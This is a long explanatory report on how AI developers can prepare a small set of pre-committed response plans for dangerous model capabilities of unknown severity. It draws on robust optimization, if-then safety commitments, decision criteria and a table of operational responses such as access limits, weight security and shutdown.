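# Pre-committed response plans for AI developers facing unknown threat severity

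## What it means to fix a few plans now and choose one later

A pre-committed response plan is a set of actions that an AI developer fixes in advance and will carry out if a certain kind of threat appears. Such plans matter because a developer may learn that a model has a dangerous capability before it learns how serious the danger is, and because some responses work only if prepared beforehand. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning and logistics, study the similar problem of how to pick a few plans before an uncertain event and use the best one afterwards. For AI specifically, developers and policy analysts have drafted commitments that tie particular safeguards to particular capabilities.

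A developer's evaluators might test a new model before release and find that it gives serious help with cyberattacks, without anyone yet knowing how much. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes two different capabilities that could explain this finding. The model might dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable new software vulnerabilities. Or it might raise a moderately resourced state's whole cyber program to the level of the top intelligence services, so that the state could disable critical infrastructure at scale or steal the weights of future AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are all a thief needs to run it).

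The developer has to be ready before knowing whether even the narrower capability will turn out well or badly. Software makers might use it mostly to find and patch their own flaws. But Karnofsky thinks annual damage in the tens of billions of dollars would be plausible if attackers produced exploits faster than defenders could issue patches, though he concedes that the case for very high damage is probably weaker here than for some other risks on his list.

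### Three ways to be ready

A developer could write one plan and apply it however severe the threat turns out to be. To be safe, that plan has to suit the worst threat, so it will be needlessly harsh for milder ones, and a model that mostly helps defenders will be locked away with the rest. Planners of proton radiotherapy face the same problem. The beam has to hit the tumor, although the patient never lies in exactly the planned position and nobody can predict exactly how deep the protons will travel. Qiu, Ajdari and colleagues (2025) point out in *A K-adaptability Approach to Proton Radiation Therapy Robust Treatment Planning* that a single plan covering every such scenario can be too conservative. When the tumor must receive a minimum dose and nearby organs must stay below a maximum, there may be no plan that satisfies both limits in all scenarios, and medical physicists then adjust the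 limits until some plan does.

The developer could also prepare nothing in particular and work out a response once it knows the threat. Ideally, it would then devise and carry out the best possible action, which is called the *fully adaptive response*. Real improvisation is much worse, since the best action may need staff, contracts or security systems that the developer does not yet have.

A developer could instead prepare a *plan set* of K response plans in advance and choose one when the threat appears. K is a small whole number, such as 2 or 4. *Streamlining emergency response* (Weller and Oliveira, 2025) models the supply of regions hit by disasters. It proposes a limited set of response plans as a compromise between a proactive response, which is ready but rigid, and a reactive one, which fits the disaster but starts only after it.

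### The order of events

With a plan set, things happen in this order:

1. The developer prepares. It decides on and pays for everything that must exist before anyone knows the threat (this is the *preparation*), and it writes the K plans.
2. The threat appears, and the developer learns its severity and whatever else determines which plan is best, for instance whether attackers already have a comparable tool. These unknown quantities together form the *threat description*.
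3. The developer chooses the plan in the set that does best against this threat. It does not write a new one.
4. It carries the plan out.

The learning in step 2 is an assumption, and often an optimistic one. Qiu and colleagues assume that clinicians can find out how far the protons traveled off target, but note that current technology cannot measure this exactly. An evaluation of a model's cyber skills will likewise give the developer only an estimate of the threat, perhaps a poor one.

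### The formula

Operations researchers call the problem of choosing the plan set K-adaptability, or finite adaptability. Kurtz (2024), in *Bounding the Optimal Number of Policies for Robust K-Adaptability*, states it in essentially this form:

$$\min_{x,\;y^1,\dots,y^K}\;\;\max_{\xi}\;\;\min_{i=1,\dots,K}\; f(x,\,y^i,\,\xi)$$

Here $x$ is the preparation, which in the cyber case might include a secure store for the weights and a system for checking who the customers are. The response plans are $y^1$ to $y^K$. The preparation limits what they can be, because the developer can't serve only vetted customers without a way to vet them. The threat description is $\xi$ (xi), which can be anything in the *uncertainty set*, the set of all threat descriptions that the developer is not willing to rule out. The cost of using plan number $i$ after preparation $x$ against threat $\xi$ is $f(x, y^i, \xi)$,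 which can include harm to outsiders as well as the developer's own losses.

The three operations, read from left to right, follow the order of events. First, the developer picks a preparation and K plans to keep the cost low. The maximum then represents the threat with the highest cost for that choice. It uses no probabilities, so the developer doesn't need to know how likely each threat is. Finally, the developer picks the best of its K plans for the threat that occurred. The result is the worst-case cost of the best available preparation and set of plans.

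The fully adaptive response has a formula that differs in one place:

$$\min_{x}\;\;\max_{\xi}\;\;\min_{y}\; f(x,\,y,\,\xi)$$

The developer now chooses the action $y$ after it sees $\xi$, and may choose any action that its preparation allows. With a plan set, it writes all the $y$'s before it sees $\xi$ and afterwards chooses only the number $i$.

A plan is unworkable for a threat if it breaks a safety requirement under that threat or if nobody can carry it out. *K-Adaptability in Two-Stage Mixed-Integer Robust Optimization* (Subramanyam, Gounaris and Wiesemann, 2018) assigns an infinite cost to a set of plans if any threat in the uncertainty set leaves it without a workable plan. This convention is harsh, but it suits a developer whose concern is catastrophe. The simplest way to avoid the infinite cost is to include at least one plan that is workable against every threat, however expensive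 that plan is.

### From one plan to full adaptation

If K is 1, the last minimum has only one candidate, so the problem reduces to the single fixed plan. As long as writing extra plans adds no cost, increasing K may lower the worst-case cost but cannot raise it, because the developer can always leave the extra plans unused. The worst-case cost also cannot fall below that of the fully adaptive response.

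An example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose the preparation is already in place, the model's help to attackers may be minor, serious or extreme, and the developer has three possible plans.

| Response plan | Minor help | Serious help | Extreme help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model on sale and monitor its use | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Sell only to vetted customers | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Withdraw the model and lock down its weights | 9 | 7 | 5 |

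Withdrawal has its highest loss, 9, when the help is minor, because defenders then lose a useful tool for little gain in safety. A developer that may keep only one plan should still choose withdrawal, since the worst-case loss is 12 for vetting and 20 for monitoring. With two plans, it should keep vetting and withdrawal, then vet customers if the help proves minor or serious and withdraw the model if it proves extreme. This lowers the worst-case loss to 5. Adding monitoring as a third plan leaves the worst case at 5, which is also the fully adaptive value if these three actions are the only ones available. The third plan does reduce the loss from a minor threat from 4 to 1, but that improvement doesn't count under a standard based only on the worst case.

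*K-Adaptability in Two-Stage Robust Binary Programming* (Hanasusanto, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2014) gives a mathematical example in which the value of a second plan depends on when each action is workable. Two unknown quantities, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, each lie between −1 and 1, and there are two possible actions. The cautious action is always workable and costs $-(\xi_1+\xi_2)$. The other costs $\xi_1+\xi_2$ and is workable only when neither quantity is above zero. A decision maker who must settle on one action in advance has to choose the cautious one, which costs 2 in the worst case, when both quantities equal −1. In that case the other action is workable and costs −2. A decision maker who keeps both actions ready needs the cautious one only when a quantity exceeds zero, and the cost then stays below 1, though it can come arbitrarily close. The second plan therefore halves the worst-case cost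 and, because there are no other actions, achieves full adaptation.

How much a single plan loses depends on the problem. Hanasusanto and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Bertsimas and Goyal, who proved that for certain symmetric uncertainty sets the best single plan costs at most twice as much as full adaptation, or at most four times as much when uncertainty affects the costs as well as the requirements. There is no particular reason to expect a developer's uncertainty set to have the symmetry that the proof needs. Qiu and colleagues found that their sets of treatment plans raised the lowest dose to the tumor in the worst scenario by up to 4.52 gray on average, compared with the conventional single plan. They give 50 gray as an example of a required minimum. The test covered five head and neck patients and relied on simulated errors, so it shows that a gain is possible but gives little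 evidence of its usual size.

### Where the two ideas come from

*Finite Adaptability in Multistage Linear Optimization* (Dimitris Bertsimas and Constantine Caramanis, 2010) introduced finite adaptability as a manageable substitute for the fully adaptive problem, which is very hard to solve. It also gave conditions that must hold for several plans to improve on one. *On the continuity assumption of 'Finite Adaptability in Multistage Linear Optimization'* (Kedad-Sidhoum, Medvedev and Meunier, 2023) proved that, under a certain condition, the cost of the best plan set approaches the fully adaptive cost as K grows without limit. It also showed that the continuity condition used in the 2010 paper does not guarantee this convergence.

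The correction concerns actions that vary continuously. If the number of possible actions is finite, a set of plans that contains all of them matches the fully adaptive response, as Hanasusanto and colleagues note, and the hope is that far fewer plans will do nearly as well. Most of a developer's big decisions are choices among a finite number of options, such as whether to release the model or hold it back, and whether to restrict access or leave it open. But when a developer sets a usage limit that can take any value, adding more plans is not guaranteed to bring the result arbitrarily close to the fully adaptive response.

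In a 2015 paper in *Operations Research*, Hanasusanto and colleagues extended the method from two plans to any number for problems with yes-or-no decisions. Their decision maker "pre-commits" to K policies and can later choose only among them. The word means less here than it does in AI policy, because the decision maker hasn't promised anyone anything.

The promise is central to the other tradition. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives the general form of an *if-then commitment* as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also promises to delay deployment or development if it needs time to put the safeguards in place. In Karnofsky's example, a model could give a malicious person without relevant expertise enough help to have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may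 then deploy the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined person from getting such help, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. If the developer cannot do both, it should not deploy the model or even store it.

Karnofsky credits the term to another paper, but he helped develop the ideas behind the practice in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The first companies published policies of this kind late that year. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had relatively detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write one. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so he is not a neutral observer.

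A single if-then commitment resembles one response plan plus the observation that triggers it. Several commitments with different thresholds begin to resemble a plan set. In OpenAI's framework, as Karnofsky described it in 2024, a model still rated "high" after safeguards could not be deployed, and one still rated "critical" could not be developed further. But nobody derived those steps by minimizing a worst-case cost, and Karnofsky's essay has no formula for how many steps there should be. The optimization papers don't model a public that the decision maker must convince or a commercial reason to abandon a plan.

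No published work appears to apply finite adaptability to an AI developer's response plans, so this report connects the two literatures without direct support from either. A theorem about K plans applies to a developer only to the extent that the developer's costs and threats meet the theorem's assumptions. Similarly, a company's adoption of an if-then commitment does not show that the commitment is the best available plan.

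### Why not wait and decide on the day

A plan set can at best equal the fully adaptive response, so the case for having one must rest on factors the formula omits, most obviously time. In his essay on tripwires, Karnofsky reserves if-then commitments for safeguards that are very costly or need long preparation, and sometimes invention. If a quick and cheap measure removes a risk, the developer can take it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible. His examples of slow safeguards include a model that refuses harmful requests however cleverly the user phrases them, which was an unsolved problem when he wrote, and security strong enough to stop thieves who have help from insiders. He also cites Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of finishing its next level of safeguards in time. In the cyber case, a developer can't carry out a plan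 that begins with moving the weights to a high-security store if no such store exists.

Weller and Oliveira observe that placing relief supplies before a disaster makes the response faster but takes more resources overall. A developer that prepares in advance will likewise pay for security and vetting systems it may never need. Less is wasted when several plans use the same preparations. Karnofsky points out that many threats call for similar safeguards, above all strong security for model weights, and finds it plausible that these would also help against risks nobody has noticed yet.

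Approval takes time too, which is a reason both to write the plans early and to keep them few. The parallel with radiotherapy is closest here. Kurtz remarks that radiotherapy and disaster management call for a small number of solutions because a doctor or planner has to approve each one. Qiu and colleagues describe how a clinic can compute a few treatment plans in advance and each day select the one that best fits the patient's anatomy. A new plan each day might fit slightly better, but someone would have to check it each day. An AI developer's plan to cut off customers or call in the authorities will need the consent of lawyers, security staff and perhaps the board. They can examine three plans properly in a quiet month, but they can hardly examine thirty, or a new one overnight.

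Subramanyam and colleagues observe that people tend to deal with uncertainty by making a few contingency plans rather than working out the best response to every possible future. Their mathematics gives this habit some support, because choosing among K given plans is always computationally easy, whereas devising the best action from scratch may not be. Finding the best K plans beforehand is harder. Qiu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even for their radiotherapy problem, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. This arrangement suits a developer because it can do the hard thinking before it has a launch date to protect or a rival about to release something similar.

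Outsiders can also read a plan written in advance, object to it and later compare it with what the developer did. Karnofsky sees a political advantage as well, because people who disagree about how soon a dangerous capability will arrive may accept the same if-then commitment. Those who think it imminent can expect the commitment to bring real safeguards soon, while those who think it remote can expect little beyond the cost of evaluations. This works only if they agree on the text before the test results arrive and the developer keeps its word. Karnofsky doubts that voluntary commitments alone will hold companies back from large commercial opportunities.

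These arguments don't justify a plan set for every kind of threat. Karnofsky admits that today's commitments may later look irrelevant because the most important risks turn out to be ones nobody analyzed. He also thinks people may best handle some harms that build up through many small incidents by noticing them and reacting. He expects this to address much of the problem of AI-assisted fraud, since early losses might lead banks to invest in better detection before the damage grows too large. A developer that expects its model's cyber skills to cause gradual harm of this kind needs a plan set much less than one that fears a sudden attack on the power grid.

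## Describing the possible threats and setting the standard for a good plan

Before a developer writes a plan set, it has to decide which threats the plans must cope with and what makes one plan better than another. If it leaves a kind of threat off its list, it may have no workable plan when that threat appears. Two developers with the same list and the same estimates of losses can still choose opposite plans if one wants to limit the worst outcome and the other wants a good result on average.

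### What belongs in the threat description

The severity of a threat usually depends on more than one factor. Suppose again that evaluators find that a model helps with cyberattacks. The developer needs to know how much harm the capability allows, which could range from nuisance break-ins to a disabled power grid. It also needs to know whether outsiders already have the weights or unauthorized access to the model, since withdrawing the model from sale doesn't affect a stolen copy. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024), a study of how the US government could handle AI emergencies, warns that the theft or leak of a powerful model's weights may significantly undermine the government's ability to respond. The developer would also lose much of its own control.

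How soon others will have the capability limits what a delay can achieve. If a rival is about to publish a similar model in two weeks, holding this one back gives defenders only two weeks to patch their software. The developer can spend longer watching and learning if the harm can be reversed. A bank can refund a fraudulent payment, for example, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

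A developer could extend this list of unknowns forever, so a reasonable test is to keep only those that could change which plan is best. To apply it, the developer holds the other unknowns fixed, varies this one across the whole range it can't rule out, and checks whether the best plan changes. It then repeats the check with different values for the other unknowns, because unknowns interact. For example, a rival's release date matters a great deal while the weights are secure, but hardly at all once they are on the open internet. Wasil and colleagues include the public's perception of AI among the variables for a scenario in which a model escapes human control. That may well matter to a government, but the developer can leave it out because it would seldom change whether to restrict the model immediately.

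The test can mislead when an unknown never changes which plan is best but multiplies the losses from choosing a wrong one. The number of customers might be such an unknown, and it should then go into the loss estimates. The result also depends on which plans are considered. If every plan leaves the model weights where they are, the risk of theft may look irrelevant only because nobody has written a plan to move them.

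The developer builds the uncertainty set by combining these unknowns and removing the combinations it can rule out. For example, three levels of harm, a yes or no for escape, three answers to when others will have the capability (now, within a year, later) and a yes or no for reversibility make 36 combinations. But if the weights have escaped, somebody else has the capability now, which rules out 12 combinations and leaves 24. Removing impossible combinations matters most to a developer that plans for the worst case, since a single one could otherwise determine its plan.

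### Choosing scenarios without predicting them

A developer still has to fill the set with concrete scenarios. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue against starting with the most likely ones, though their advice is for governments, not developers. They note that an influenza pandemic headed the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Experts' forecasts of when major AI advances will come differ by orders of magnitude. This is *deep uncertainty*, where the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for calculating them.

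Mengesha and colleagues therefore choose scenarios for variety. They take four classes of threat and set three two-way distinctions for each before collecting any scenarios.

| Threat class | Distinctions |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many hold the capability; the harm is tangible or intangible; AI has or has not begun to improve itself recursively |
| Concentration of power | Someone does or does not intend the outcome; the actor has or lacks authority to use the capability this way; the AI acts alone or a human approves the crucial step |
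| AI and biology | Intended or not; authorized or not; few or many hold the capability |
| AI and cyberattack | Intended or not; few or many hold the capability; the AI acts alone or a human approves |

Three two-way distinctions give 2³ = 8 combinations, so each of the four classes should have eight scenarios, for a total of 32. The pilot library has slightly fewer, with 28 by one count in the paper and 29 by another. Where several scenarios fitted a combination, the researchers preferred the more severe.

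This process is meant to avoid a mistake made in US emergency planning. Of the 15 National Planning Scenarios that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used, 12 were about terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities favored terrorism at the expense of other threats. A developer whose evaluators mostly know cybersecurity could easily repeat the mistake. Giving every scenario equal weight would not fix this, because a threat that appears in 12 scenarios would count 12 times, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge.

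They next list 65 things a government might need to be able to do, each a pairing of an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For every scenario, raters put each capability through three yes-or-no gates:

- *Applicable*: does it meet a need that the scenario creates?
- *Deployable*: could a competent government field it in time without specific preparation?
- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it, because nothing could realistically replace it?

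Raters also score each capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. The scales are coarse because a few raters can produce a reliable ordering more easily than reliable fine-grained scores. The government applies a decision rule only after the rating, and the paper offers five. Each capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it satisfies the rule.

- *No-regret* counts scenarios in which the capability is applicable and at least partly effective, without severe side effects.
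- *Decisive-only* demands the top score for effectiveness.
- *Do-no-harm* accepts partial effectiveness but allows no cost beyond money and effort.
- *Load-bearing* counts scenarios in which the capability helps and has no substitute.
- *Worst-case* is the same as load-bearing but considers only threats to humanity's existence.

"No-regret" here means useful and unlikely to backfire. It has nothing to do with minimax regret, which compares a plan with the best alternative.

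In the pilot, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which institutional mobilization satisfied in 4 percent of scenarios. Containing a deployed model satisfied it in 32 percent, the highest share. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable, so having 11 of them might be no better than having none. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise at 62 percent for loss of control and 36 percent for cyberattacks.

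These figures deserve little weight. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and did the rating itself instead of recruiting a panel of experts. It calls the assessments "arguably underpowered" and treats the rankings as tentative.

A developer can borrow the method more safely than the results. It can fix its distinctions in advance and look for a scenario for every combination, including those its staff find dull. The deployable gate is directly useful, because any safeguard that fails it has to be part of the preparation. The pilot also found about as much variation within a threat class as between classes. If that result holds, a developer shouldn't write one "cyber plan" and assume it covers eight quite different cyber scenarios. The list of capabilities is less useful to a developer, since many of them depend on a state's legal powers. For example, a developer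 can shut off its own servers but cannot order a cloud company to shut off a thief's. Mengesha and colleagues also deliberately left triggers out of the method.

### Testing a plan against many futures

People can rate 28 scenarios by hand, but *Robust Decision Making* (RDM), a method from the US research institute RAND Corporation, uses computers to examine far more. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, present it as an alternative to planning around a single best-estimate future. Analysts model how a plan would turn out under given conditions and run the model for a great many combinations of them. They search the results for what distinguishes the futures in which the plan fails. The planners then revise the plan and test it again.

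*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022), a philosophical assessment of RDM, describes a study of climate policy by Robalino and Lempert (2000). The study compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and the two together across 1,611 possible futures, each with a different combination of parameter values. It scored each policy by how far it fell short of the best policy for that future. The tax and subsidies together could beat the tax alone if buyers' preferences varied and either the technologies brought increasing returns to scale or buyers could learn about them by adopting them. The final step of an RDM analysis is to search the wider range of possibilities for counterexamples to the recommendation.

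An AI developer might test a plan to sell only to vetted customers by simulating it across many possible futures. The simulations could show that the plan works at every level of harm while the model's weights are secure, but fails in nearly every future in which someone has stolen them. The developer could then add a step, such as warning software makers early about the flaws the model can find, and rerun the simulations.

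*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the suitability of RDM and similar techniques for frontier AI as largely untested. Mogensen and Thorstad note that there is also little evidence from other fields that RDM improves long-term policy, because the methods are recent and the outcomes lie far in the future. A developer would also have to guess at much of its model. Even a crude model can reveal that a plan depends on the weights being secure, but the developer would still need a standard for choosing between a plan that does badly in a few futures and one that does moderately well in all of them.

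### Three standards, one example

Let $s$ measure severity, from 0 for a harmless capability to 1 for the worst one the developer considers possible. Suppose the developer may keep only one plan and must use it whatever $s$ turns out to be. (Having several plans ready would make the choice matter less, but the differences are easiest to see with one.) Using invented figures, suppose the loss is $100s$ if the developer monitors the model's use, $20+40s$ if it restricts access, and $50+5s$ if it halts the model's development and use. If the developer knew $s$, it would monitor below 1/3, restrict between 1/3 and 6/7, and halt above 6/7.

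It doesn't know $s$, so it has to compare whole plans. Writing $f(y,s)$ for the cost of plan $y$ at severity $s$, it can choose the plan that minimizes one of these three quantities:

$$\text{worst-case cost:}\quad \max_{s} f(y,s)$$

$$\text{largest regret:}\quad \max_{s}\,\bigl[f(y,s)-\min_{y'} f(y',s)\bigr]$$

$$\text{expected cost:}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[f(y,s)]$$

Regret is how much more the chosen plan costs than the best plan for the threat that occurred would have. Only expected cost needs probabilities, and the table assumes that every severity is equally likely.

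| Plan | Cost at s = 0 | Cost at s = 1 | Worst-case cost | Largest regret | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0 | 100 | 100 | 45 | 50 |
| Restrict | 20 | 60 | 60 | **20** | **40** |
| Halt | 50 | 55 | **55** | 50 | 52.5 |

Halting has the lowest worst-case cost, and restriction is best by the other two standards. Each plan's cost is linear in $s$, so its regret is largest at one end of the range. At $s=0$ monitoring has zero cost, so restriction has a regret of 20 and halting a regret of 50. At $s=1$ halting is best, so monitoring has a regret of 45 and restriction a regret of 5.

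### Does worst-case planning always recommend stopping?

Judging a plan by its worst-case cost gives the developer a guarantee. If the developer's estimates are right and the threat lies within the uncertainty set, halting will never cost more than 55. This guarantee is valuable when a company or a society could not recover from a larger loss.

However, because losses under all three plans rise with severity, the guarantee requires the developer to choose as if it knew that $s$ was 1. At that severity, halting leads to a loss 5 smaller than restriction does, but its loss is 30 larger if the capability proves harmless, and restriction has the smaller loss at every severity below 6/7. A survey of climate economics, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), calls decisions of this type "often too conservative." Mogensen and Thorstad make a related objection, that rules that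 judge a policy by the most pessimistic of several probability estimates give extreme views too much power, because the policy's performance under moderate views makes no difference.

Stopping AI development has a worst case of its own. This answers the objection that worst-case planning will always recommend stopping because someone can always imagine a worse result of going on. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a proposed treaty to halt work that advances toward superintelligence. It lists the harms of halting by mistake, including the loss of economic, scientific and medical benefits and the risk of falling behind countries that don't sign or don't comply. A developer that halts alone could similarly let a less careful rival take the lead.

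Including such costs can change which response is best. If halting cost $56+5s$, its worst case would be 61 and the developer would restrict access instead. Evidence can also change the choice. If tests ruled out any severity above 0.8, the worst-case costs would be 80 for monitoring, 52 for restriction and 54 for halting, so restriction would be best. If the tests ruled out anything above 0.3, monitoring would be best. Worst-case planning therefore doesn't always recommend halting.

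But the reply is weaker than it looks when the stakes are highest. The same analysis of the treaty gives human extinction as the consequence of wrongly continuing, and no list of lost benefits will outweigh that. Comparing worst outcomes therefore favors a halt unless the developer can rule out extinction, or unless extinction remains possible after halting, perhaps because a rival would build the same system. If extinction is possible either way, both choices have the same worst outcome, and the comparison gives the developer no reason to prefer one, even if extinction is far more likely under the other.

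### Regret

Halting does so badly under minimax regret because the rule counts lost opportunities as well as damage. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a plan's maximum regret as the most it could fall short of the best choice in any possible state of the world. Climate economists already use the rule when they cannot agree on quantities such as how strongly the climate responds to emissions. It also suits people who must justify a decision later. A developer's board will want to know whether another plan would have been much better, and minimax regret selects the plan with the smallest maximum shortfall.

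The main fault of minimax regret is that the ranking of two plans can depend on a third. Suppose the leading developers could agree on a joint shutdown with a cost of $90-85s$, which is high when the threat is mild and rivals need persuading, and low when it is severe. The lowest possible cost at $s=1$ is now 5. The largest regret becomes 50 for halting, 55 for restriction, 90 for the joint shutdown and 95 for monitoring. Adding the joint shutdown makes the developer switch from restriction to halting, even though it doesn't choose the joint shutdown. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to a spoiler candidate in an election, and think it a serious defect because people can divide or combine policies almost arbitrarily. A developer could change the result, even by accident, through its choice of plans to compare.

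Regret also leaves out harm that no plan could avoid. If every plan led to the same disaster, each would have a regret of zero. Mogensen and Thorstad give the example of a runaway greenhouse effect that makes the Earth uninhabitable, which would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

### Expected cost

Expected cost takes every severity into account and gives remote possibilities a small weight instead of letting them rule out a plan. It works best where events are familiar. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) gives the usual formula for annual risk as $R=\sum_i f_i c_i$, where $f_i$ is the annual frequency of each adverse event and $c_i$ is its consequence. The formula requires a complete list of events and a frequency for each. Gutfraind and Bier argue that systems built on language models seldom meet these conditions, especially when attackers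 adapt, but that developers can move toward using probabilities as data accumulate.

Some would use probabilities even when severity is unknown. Mogensen and Thorstad cite the philosopher John Broome, who advises climate policymakers to make their best guess at the probabilities and follow the expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that a policy that is best under that guess may be disastrous under others that fit the evidence equally well. In the invented example, expected cost depends only on average severity. A developer that puts the average at 0.3 will choose monitoring, because its expected cost is 30 and that of restriction is 32. If the right average is 0.8, monitoring has an expected cost of 80 and restriction 52, so the developer has accepted a possible loss of 28 to save 2.

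Treating every severity as equally likely is still a guess, and the result depends on the scale used. If evaluators reported severity on another scale, $t$, with $s=t^3$, and treated every value of $t$ as equally likely, average severity would be 1/4 and monitoring would become the best plan. Averages also depend on which scenarios are listed. An unweighted average over a list like FEMA's mostly measures performance against terrorism. Duplicate scenarios do not affect worst-case cost or worst-case regret, because both depend on maximums, but a single missing or far-fetched scenario can change which plan is best by either measure.

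*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* argues that cost-benefit analysis is ill suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, and that it handles harms nobody can quantify poorly. The second problem affects all three standards, because each starts from a cost figure for every plan at each severity.

### Setting a limit first

Mogensen and Thorstad see more promise in a fixed definition of "good enough." The planner would choose the option that meets it across the widest range of possibilities, and adding options would not change how the existing ones rank. With a cost limit of 50, restriction qualifies up to a severity of 0.75, monitoring up to 0.5, and halting only at 0, so the planner would choose restriction. With a limit of 55, halting qualifies at every severity, so the planner would choose halting. They concede that measuring the width of a range looks suspiciously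 like assuming that everything in it is equally likely.

A developer can avoid that measurement by using the limit only to exclude unworkable plans, then comparing the rest by regret. If the limit is 65 at every severity, monitoring is excluded, and restriction is preferred because its largest regret is 5, compared with 30 for halting. If the limit is 58, only halting remains. Whoever sets the limit may therefore decide whether the developer stops, and must judge how much harm is intolerable without help from any of the three formulas.

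## Writing plans that can be carried out

A safety limit excludes plans that would do too much harm, but a developer can still write a plan it cannot carry out. To avoid this, it must know what each response requires beforehand, then decide who will act, in what order and by when.

### Seven responses and their preparation

Most plans will combine several of the responses below. The speeds are rough estimates for a developer that runs the model on servers it controls.

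| Response | What must exist beforehand | Speed | Main cost | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit users or functions | Vetted customers, separate switches for risky functions, an older model for everyone else | Hours, or weeks if vetting starts from nothing | Lost sales; some defenders lose a tool | Yes |
| Strengthen safeguards | Monitoring staff, spare computing power, people who attack the safeguards to test them | Minutes to block an account, months to build a new safeguard | Refusals of harmless requests, computing power | Yes |
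| Secure the weights | Isolated storage, background checks, an incident team on duty day and night | Hours to move the weights, months or years to build the storage | Slower research, large fixed expense | Yes, but it can't undo an earlier theft |
| Withdraw a released model | Control of every server that runs it, contracts that permit interruption | Minutes to hours | Revenue; customers' own services may fail | Mostly, though some customers won't return |
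| Stop internal use | A central stop control, staff who can work without the model | Seconds to minutes | Slower research and security work | Yes |
| Stop training | Saved copies of the partly trained model | Minutes | Idle chips, a lost lead | Yes, except for the lost time |
| Notify authorities | Named contacts, a secure channel, a draft report | Hours | Possible leaks, less control over what follows | No |

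Preparation often takes far longer than the response. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI gave access to GPT-6 Cyber, which can find software vulnerabilities and help write exploits for them, to a few customers it had already vetted. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that these customers came from an access tier for authorized security work, and that OpenAI planned to admit the tier's other approved customers over the following weeks. A company without such a tier would have had to vet people first. Google also withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public that September, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

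New safeguards take longer. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The method had to match the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives October 6 as the completion date, nearly three months ahead of the target but more than seven months after the company set the goal. No developer could promise such a method within a week unless it already had one. Safeguards also need computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, so a developer whose servers are all busy would have to stop something else first.

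OpenAI can stop the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice the problem and reach someone authorized to give the order.

Even a developer that would never choose to withdraw a model needs a procedure for doing so, because a government may force it to. El Colombiano's *¿Miedo por la IA?* mentions that the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models, which the company had released publicly in June 2026.

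When severity is uncertain, quick and reversible actions belong near the start of a plan, because they give the developer time to run more tests. For example, the developer can suspend a model for a day and then restore it. A warning to the government can't be taken back, but it has little downside, so the fact that it is irreversible is a poor reason to delay it. Publishing the weights deserves much more caution, because the developer can't recall them afterwards.

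### What a complete plan contains

A complete plan has six parts: a trigger, actions in order, a person with authority, a deadline, reserved resources and a condition for ending it.

A trigger must be something people can observe, such as "the model broke into 3 of 20 practice systems", rather than a description of the threat, such as "the model could cause a catastrophe". Good triggers can be hard to write, even for a company that tries hard. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model meets the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple over some period, their combined gain is 9-fold, and a doubled pace would mean a gain of $9^2=81$-fold in the same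 period. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize."

The trigger must also come early enough for the developer to prepare. If the developer needs three more months to prepare when a warning arrives, and the model could become dangerous in two, the warning comes a month late. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, and Google may test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up.

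The order of the actions matters because taking one too early can undermine another. If the developer announces that its model finds flaws in a popular program before it tells the program's maker, it tells attackers where to look. If engineers shut down a misbehaving system before they save its logs, investigators may never learn what it did.

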